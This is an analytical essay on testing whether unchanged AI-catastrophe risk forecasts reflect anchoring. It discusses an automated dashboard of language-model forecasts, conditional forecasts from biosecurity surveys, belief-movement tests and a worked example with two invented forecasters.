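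### Models that start afresh each time

The Forecasting Research Institute launched the Automated AI Risk Outlook in September 2026. This dashboard publishes the median of four leading language models' estimates of the risk of various catastrophes. At launch the models were OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.5 Pro and Anthropic's Fable 5.1 and Opus 5. The institute argues that models can answer many more questions than people can without tiring, and can take account of the latest news each time.

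| Probability that AI causes a global catastrophe | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four models, September 2026 | 0.47% | 6% | 12.3% |
| Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, May and June 2026 | 0.3% | 2% | 5% |
| AI experts in the 2022 tournament | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |

A language model that starts each session without a record of its previous answer can't stick to that answer out of habit or pride, as the forecaster who published 5% might. But its training data or search results may include her 5% and other people's estimates, which could influence its answer. Kauk had similar doubts about whether models' answers were independent.

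The models' estimate for 2050 is three times as high as the latest expert panel's, so they evidently didn't copy it. Their estimate is much closer to that of the AI experts of 2022. The models also put the probability of catastrophe from any cause by 2100 at 19%, close to the 20% given by the tournament's experts. The models may be reproducing the tournament's results, or the same arguments may have led them to similar estimates. The match could also be a coincidence, because the models' individual estimates for 2050 ranged from 1.5% for Opus 5 to 7.5% for GPT-6 Astra, and a different set of four might not have matched any group of experts.

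Inheritance could become harder to detect because the dashboard's figures are public and next year's models could draw on them. If those models also produce 6%, the estimate may come from a new assessment of the evidence or from the published figure. Narayanan and Kapoor predicted that human forecasters would converge on published medians in this way, and the same could happen among models even if none has a record of its previous answers.

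The dashboard can also have the opposite problem, a total that moves when no forecaster has changed its estimate. The institute includes the models that score highest on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a measure of general ability, so newer models will replace the present four. The median of four forecasts is the average of the middle two, so the 6% median for 2050 means that those two add up to 12%. If a new model that gives 8% replaced Opus 5, which gives 1.5%, the median would rise to between 6.75% and 7.5%. As with AI Impacts' surveys, only the sample would have changed, though a reader might take the rise as new information about the world.

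The institute trusts the models mainly because of their short-run accuracy. In July 2026, one of them matched superforecasters on ForecastBench, the institute's test of forecasting ability. That is good evidence about questions that resolve within months, but weaker evidence about forecasts for 2050, because the accuracy of people's short-run forecasts in the 2022 tournament was almost unrelated to their long-run estimates.

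The models' answers are also less consistent than they first appear. They put the probability of catastrophe from any cause at 0.04% within twelve months and 1.1% by the end of 2030, of which AI accounts for 0.01 and 0.47 percentage points. That leaves a risk from other causes, such as nuclear war and natural pandemics, of 0.03% in the first year but 0.6% over the following three and a third years, or about 0.18% a year. There is no obvious reason for those dangers to become six times as likely after next September. Part of the jump may arise because subtracting medians is inexact and because a disaster that starts within the year may take longer to kill a tenth of humanity. Still, one would expect this pattern if the models respond to "within a year" with a tiny number instead of working out a yearly rate.

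### Forecasts that commit the forecaster in advance

The conditional forecast is the dashboard's most useful feature for judging a stable total. Each model predicts the highest score any AI will have on the Epoch Capabilities Index in six months, then estimates the risk of catastrophe assuming a particular score. On 10 September 2026, the median prediction for 10 March 2027 was 176. When the assumed score was at the 75th percentile of a model's own predictions, its estimate for an AI catastrophe by 2030 typically rose by a factor of 1.42, which would raise the headline figure from 0.47% to about 0.67%.

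As with the sceptics' cruxes, the possible future estimates must average to the present one. If every score in the top quarter multiplied the risk by at least 1.42, the estimates after the other three-quarters of scores would have to average at most 0.86 times the present one, because 0.25 × 1.42 + 0.75 × 0.86 = 1. So after a score outside the top quarter, the 2030 figure should fall on average to 0.40% or less, other things being equal.

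*Forecasting biosecurity risks from LLMs* reports a survey of 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters. The median expert put the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic with over 100,000 deaths at 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI reached certain levels of ability, such as matching expert teams on a virology problem-solving test. An expert who gave those answers and still said 0.3% after AI had reached those levels would need to identify something that had cut the risk by four-fifths, such as effective safeguards on the models.

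Readers of the dashboard will be able to make the same comparison in March 2027. If the top score is in the upper quarter of what the models predicted and the estimate for 2030 is still 0.47%, either other news has brought the risk back down or the models haven't followed their own conditional forecasts. To tell which, the institute would have to put the question to the four models that made those forecasts, even if newer ones have replaced them on the dashboard.

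## Tests that separate a justified stable total from an anchored one

Few human forecasters have committed themselves in advance as the dashboard's models have. An outsider usually has only two sets of component estimates and an unchanged total. Several tests can help show whether anchoring explains the unchanged total, and most work better if the forecaster applies them before publishing.

### Recalculating the total and asking for reasons

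To recalculate the total, an outsider needs the component estimates from both dates, with the same definitions, deadline and combining rule. If the product has doubled but the headline estimate hasn't, as with the forecaster's 10% and 5%, she needs to explain the difference. If the changes cancel out, she should have a separate reason for each one.

A good reason is evidence that arrived between the two dates, bears on that stage and is strong enough to justify the change. Suppose the forecaster cuts her deaths stage from 25% to 12.5%, which brings the product back to 5%, and cites better defences against engineered pathogens. If pathogens accounted for 10 of the 25 percentage points, even perfect defences would lower the stage only to 15%, and her total would be 6%. The only reason so far for cutting the stage further, to 12.5%, is that it restores her old total.

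Suppose a forecaster raises her probability for one stage and lowers it for another, leaving her total unchanged. She may be anchored if she already knew her reason for lowering the second stage when she made her first estimate, or if her reason is that the total would otherwise have seemed too high. It is also suspicious if the same stage falls every time another rises, particularly if she has little evidence about it.

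The test can fail because people are good at finding reasons afterwards. The forecaster can guard against this by writing down each stage estimate and its justification before calculating the product. The test can also be unfair to someone who made a justified change for many small reasons that she can't reconstruct.

### Reversing the news

The forecaster can also ask what she would have published if the news had gone the other way. Suppose slow progress would have lowered her probability for the arrival stage from 50% to 30%. With the other stages unchanged, her total would have been 30% × 40% × 25% = 3%. If she would have published 3% after slow progress but stays at 5% after fast progress, and the two were equally likely, her total beforehand should have been 4%, because a present estimate has to equal the probability-weighted average of the possible future ones.

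If she would have raised another stage to get back to 5%, she is probably choosing her stages to fit the total. But a forecaster could legitimately reach 5% in both cases. The forecaster who divided AI's arrival into early and late stayed at 5% after fast progress because she thought an escape was as likely with early arrival as across all the other possibilities. Equally strong evidence of slow progress would have lowered her arrival stage from 50% to about 45% and raised her escape stage from 40% to about 45%, leaving the total at 5% again. To defend this, she has to accept that news about the pace of AI is not evidence about the total risk, so she would contradict herself if she then called a slowdown reassuring.

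People can easily adjust their answers to hypothetical questions once they know what the test is for. An organiser with a large panel could avoid this by asking half the members to assume fast progress and half to assume slow progress, before any news arrives.

### Hiding the old total and changing the order

People who have never seen the old total of 5% can't be anchored to it. An organiser could give the revised stages and the evidence behind them to two randomly chosen groups, tell only the first group the old total, and ask both for a direct estimate. If the first group answers 6% and the second answers 9%, seeing the old total has lowered the first group's estimate.

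That effect isn't necessarily a bias, because readers may have learned something from the 5% about the evidence the forecaster had a year ago. The organiser should therefore give both groups her original reasons and hide only the number. If her revised stages multiply to 5%, readers who saw them all could calculate the hidden number, so the organiser should leave out the stage whose change offset the others and ask readers to estimate it from the evidence.

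Small groups could easily give misleading results. If people's answers typically differ from the average by a factor of about 4.5, the organiser would need roughly 75 people per group to detect a doubling reliably. Readers may also know less than the forecaster, or may have seen other published estimates near 5%.

Another test is to vary the order of the questions. Half of a panel could estimate the total first and the stages a week later, while the other half does the reverse. People who start with the total may fit their stages to it, and people who start with the stages may just multiply them to get the total, as most of Good Judgment's superforecasters did in their first round. Agreement between the stages and the total within either half therefore proves little, so the organiser should compare the two halves. If the stages multiply to 5% among people who gave the total first and to 10%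 among those who gave the stages first, the first half has probably fitted its stages to the total.

A difference between the two halves' direct estimates is harder to interpret, because listing the stages can remind people of dangers they had forgotten. A third group could read the list and give a total without estimating the stages. If its totals match those of the people who estimated the stages first, the reminder explains the difference.

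### Conditional forecasts as commitments

A forecaster can also state in advance what her total would be if she learned a particular piece of news. If she then learns that news and nothing else relevant, conditionalization commits her to that total.

*Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* (Williams, Righetti et al., 2025) reports such commitments from a survey of experts on biological risk. Their median estimate of the yearly risk of a large human-caused epidemic was 0.3%, or 1.5% if AI matched a top team of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test. An expert who gave both numbers could put the chance of AI reaching that level in time at no more than 20%, because 20% of 1.5% is already 0.3%. This fits the panel's other answers, since the median respondent didn't expect AI to reach that level until after 2030.

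In fact, AI had reached that level by April 2025. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* reports that OpenAI's o3 model matched a group of top-performing virologists within months of the survey. AI had probably also met another of the study's conditions, which was strong performance on long-form questions about creating biological threats. Experts who stood by their conditional forecasts should therefore have raised their estimates to about 1.5%, unless they had learned something else relevant.

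A survey of a different panel, taken some months after o3's result, offers an indirect check. For *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues questioned 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists. The event they asked about was slightly broader, because an outbreak that caused $1 trillion in damage also counted. The median estimate for 2028 was 0.3%, the same as the first panel's baseline and a fifth of its conditional forecast.

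There are several possible explanations for the unchanged figure:

- **Different people.** The middle half of the second panel's answers ran from 0.005% to 1%, so two panels could easily have different medians by chance. The larger share of superforecasters is a less likely cause, because superforecasters and experts gave similar answers in the first study.
- **Safeguards.** In a scenario where AI enables half of non-experts to make influenza virus, the first panel's median expert put the risk at 1.25%. Protection against people bypassing the models' restrictions, together with compulsory screening of orders for synthetic DNA and RNA, brought this down to 0.4%. A forecaster who relies on this explanation has to expect both measures to be in place in 2028.
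- **A test that measures too little.** METR (2026) notes that o3 outperformed 94% of virology experts on questions in their own specialties, but that it was unclear how much this would help a novice in a laboratory.
- **Anchoring, or loose use of small numbers.** Some forecasters may have repeated a familiar figure, or used 0.3% to mean only "very unlikely".

A later trial by the nonprofit Active Site supported the third explanation. Active Site gave 153 novices eight weeks to complete laboratory tasks related to reconstructing a virus. Of those who could use AI, 5.2% completed all three core tasks, compared with 6.6% of those who had only the internet. But these results can't explain the second panel's 0.3%, because its members gave that figure before seeing them. They had expected AI to raise the success rate from 12% to 27%.

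After learning the results, 26 of the 65 people who answered again lowered their risk estimates, 30 left them unchanged and nine raised them. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%, below its level in the first study. Surprise seems to have had little to do with who revised. Eight of the 15 people who had predicted the trial best left their estimates unchanged, as did 22 of the other 50. Someone who thought novices' laboratory skills hardly matter to the risk could reasonably ignore a surprising result, but it seems unlikely that all 22 held that view.

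This shows how easily a conditional forecast can lapse when nobody asks the same people about it again, though it doesn't prove that any expert broke a commitment, because the two panels differed. McCaslin and colleagues suggest returning to the same people about their AI questions starting in 2030, when the first outcomes will be known.

A forecaster may also have good reason to abandon a conditional forecast. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) points out that experts on cyberattacks can draw on decades of recorded incidents, while experts on biological attacks have to reason about events that haven't happened. A forecaster who arrived at 1.5% through the second kind of reasoning might later find a flaw in it. She should then explain the flaw and withdraw the old conditional forecast, instead of leaving both numbers in print.

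Vague conditions make it easier for forecasters to avoid a commitment. Abaluck (2026), in *Conditional Regulation of Frontier AI with Automated Insider Forecasts*, proposes that high conditional forecasts should trigger government oversight of AI companies. Each forecast would have to specify the condition, the outcome and its severity, the deadline, the population covered and the AI's causal role. In Abaluck's example, the condition is that OpenAI releases GPT-7 before June 2028 without enhanced biosecurity safeguards, and the outcome is that an incident in which the model plays a substantial part kills at least a million people anywhere in the world by June 2029. Because the condition rules out the safeguards, a forecaster can't later cite them as the reason her estimate didn't rise.

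The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel puts the overall risk of an AI catastrophe by 2050 at 2%, which differs from each of its figures for slow, moderate and rapid progress. Other things being equal, the panel's estimate should therefore change after 2030, once it knows which kind of progress has occurred.

### Measuring movement over time

When a forecaster has revised a probability many times, an outsider can test the whole series without knowing what news she saw. Augenblick and Rabin (2019), in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating*, compare two quantities. *Movement* is the sum of the squared changes in her probability. *Uncertainty* is p(1 − p), which is largest at 50% and falls to zero when she knows the answer. For a rational forecaster,

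expected movement = expected fall in p(1 − p)

When a forecaster moves from p to q, the squared change minus the fall in uncertainty equals (2p − 1)(p − q). A rational forecaster's next estimate must on average equal her present one, so p − q averages zero. The squared change therefore equals the fall in uncertainty on average.

At 5%, the uncertainty is 0.05 × 0.95 = 0.0475, so she should expect that much movement by the time the outcome is known. If she learns the outcome all at once, she has a 5% chance of moving up by 0.95 and a 95% chance of moving down by 0.05, so the average squared change is 0.05 × 0.9025 + 0.95 × 0.0025 = 0.0475.

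One quiet series proves little because most of that expected movement comes from the rare case where the catastrophe happens. If the catastrophe would come without warning, a rational forecaster who starts at 5% might lower her estimate by 0.2 percentage points each year it doesn't happen, for 25 years. Her movement would be 25 × 0.002² = 0.0001, less than 1/400 of the expected amount, yet about 95% of rational forecasters in her position would have a series like this. Augenblick and Rabin show that, without further assumptions, no single series, however quiet, is evidence of irrationality.

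A single series of estimates can be evidence of irrational updating if it moves too much. Starting from 5%, a rational forecaster has at most a 5% chance of total movement above 0.95, where movement is the sum of the squared changes in probability. Five moves back and forth between 5% and 50%, counting each direction as one move, would exceed that limit.

A frozen total is even harder to detect than a slowly falling one. If the forecaster stays at 5% for a year, her movement and her reduction in uncertainty are both zero, so they match. Augenblick and Rabin acknowledge that someone who ignores a piece of news will still pass the test, because her estimates look like those of a rational person who never saw it.

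The test becomes useful with many series. In Augenblick and Rabin's models, people who give new evidence too little weight move their forecasts less than their uncertainty falls, and people who overreact move them more. As a rule of thumb, total movement across the data should be at least 3. At 5% per question, that takes about 64 independent series followed until the outcomes are known (3 ÷ 0.0475 = 63.2). Sixty-four people forecasting the same AI catastrophe wouldn't be enough, because they share one outcome and mostly see the same news. An organiser would need many forecasters and many separate events, most of them with much earlier deadlines. The result would show whether the forecasters generally underreact, but not whether one of them is anchored to 5%.

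On ordinary questions, people seem to revise their forecasts too much. Augenblick and Rabin studied over three thousand forecasters and nearly 300 geopolitical events, and found 20% more movement in the forecasts than the fall in uncertainty would justify. Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler (2021), in *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals*, found that people overreact to weak evidence and underreact to strong evidence, both in an experiment and in betting and financial markets. A forecaster who does both might show a normal amount of movement overall, even if she adjusts her total after every minor news story and barely changes it after a major one.

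Random variation can also hide underreaction. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)* (2026) says the dashboard runs every week. Suppose the 2050 figure varies randomly around 6% by about half a percentage point. That adds 2 × 0.005² = 0.00005 to the movement each week, or about 0.063 by the end of 2050. A rational forecaster at 6% should expect only 0.056 from all the news over that period, so the dashboard's figure could show too much movement even if it didn't respond to news at all.

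### Two forecasters with the same numbers

Consider two invented forecasters, Gita and Henrik, who publish identical estimates in both years.

| | Arrival | Escape | Deaths | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Year one | 40% | 50% | 30% | 6% |
| Year two | 60% | 50% | 20% | 6% |

Between the two dates, AI systems began completing month-long software projects unaided, and the largest economies agreed to pay for defences against engineered pathogens. Both forecasters raise their estimate for arrival by half and cut their estimate for deaths by a third, so the changes cancel exactly.

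In year one, Gita had given each of these events a one-in-three chance and treated them as independent. She had also recorded how she would respond to each. Arrival would be 60% if AI reached the software milestone and 30% if it didn't. Deaths would be 20% with the defences and 35% without them. Her possible totals for year two were therefore:

| | Defences funded | Defences not funded |
|---|---|---|
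| AI reaches the milestone | 60% × 50% × 20% = 6% | 60% × 50% × 35% = 10.5% |
| AI doesn't reach it | 30% × 50% × 20% = 3% | 30% × 50% × 35% = 5.25% |

The four totals average 6% when weighted by their probabilities, so her plan was coherent. Only one of them is exactly 6%, and she had given the combination that produces it a one-in-nine chance.

Henrik had recorded a single commitment, that his total would rise to 9% if AI reached the milestone, whether or not governments paid for defences. He now says that he cut deaths because "societies adapt", an argument he already knew in year one. The other tests also separate him from Gita:

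| Test | Gita | Henrik |
|---|---|---|
| Product of the year-two stages | 6% | 6% |
| Reason for cutting deaths | Defences funded since year one | An argument he already knew |
| Total if AI had missed the milestone but governments had funded the defences | 3% | 30% × 50% × 40% = 6% |
| Total when 80 readers who never saw the 6% estimate deaths from the forecaster's evidence | 60% × 50% × 21% = 6.3% | 60% × 50% × 29% = 8.7% |
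| Product when asked for the stages again, before the total | 6.3% | 9% |
| Total promised in year one for what then happened | 6% | 9% |
| Movement and fall in uncertainty | Both zero | Both zero |

Gita passes because her 6% follows from what she said before she learned the news, and would have changed if the news had been different. Henrik fails because he would have raised his estimate for deaths to 40% after slow progress and cut it to 20% after fast progress, with no evidence about deaths in either case. Recalculating the product and measuring how much the estimates moved can't distinguish the two cases.

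Henrik's total could still be closer to the truth. Governments did fund the defences, and if he had studied them, he might have had good grounds for 20%. But the tests show that he didn't reach 6% by studying them, so his unchanged figure gives readers no new information about the risk.

### What a forecaster should publish

A forecaster can make most of these tests possible by publishing both her direct and recomposed estimates, with the date of each and the order in which she made them. She should also publish the stage estimates, the definition of the event and the deadline. Carlsmith's 2022 revision gave a new total without new premises, so readers couldn't recalculate it.

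She should then give the size of the gap, her reason for it and which number she adjusted. Suppose the original forecaster judges the whole event afresh after the news and gets 6%, while her stages still multiply to 10%. She could write:

> My direct estimate is 6%, and my stages (80%, 50% and 25%) multiply to 10%. The gap is four percentage points, or a factor of 1.7. I think the stages leave out the chance that governments intervene after an early accident, but I am not sure this explains the whole gap. I publish 8%, near the geometric mean of the two. I have not changed the stage estimates to fit it.

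The last sentence matters because reconciling the two estimates would normally change the stage probabilities as well. Without it, a reader might multiply them, get 10% and assume she made an arithmetic error. If she had lowered the stage probabilities to match the 8%, she should publish the original figures next to the new ones, so that nobody takes the adjusted figures as independent support for the total.

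Panels should report the same things for each member, anonymously if necessary. In the Good Judgment study, the final median total was five times the product of the median stage estimates. If each forecaster had reported the gap between their own total and the product of their own stage estimates, readers could have seen whether most of them had one.

When she revises the estimate, she should keep the old version available, list what changed in each stage and why, and say whether she reconsidered the total or left it alone. An entry such as "I have not reviewed this figure since last year" is acceptable. She should also add one or two dated conditional forecasts of her total, so that readers can compare them with her actual total next year.
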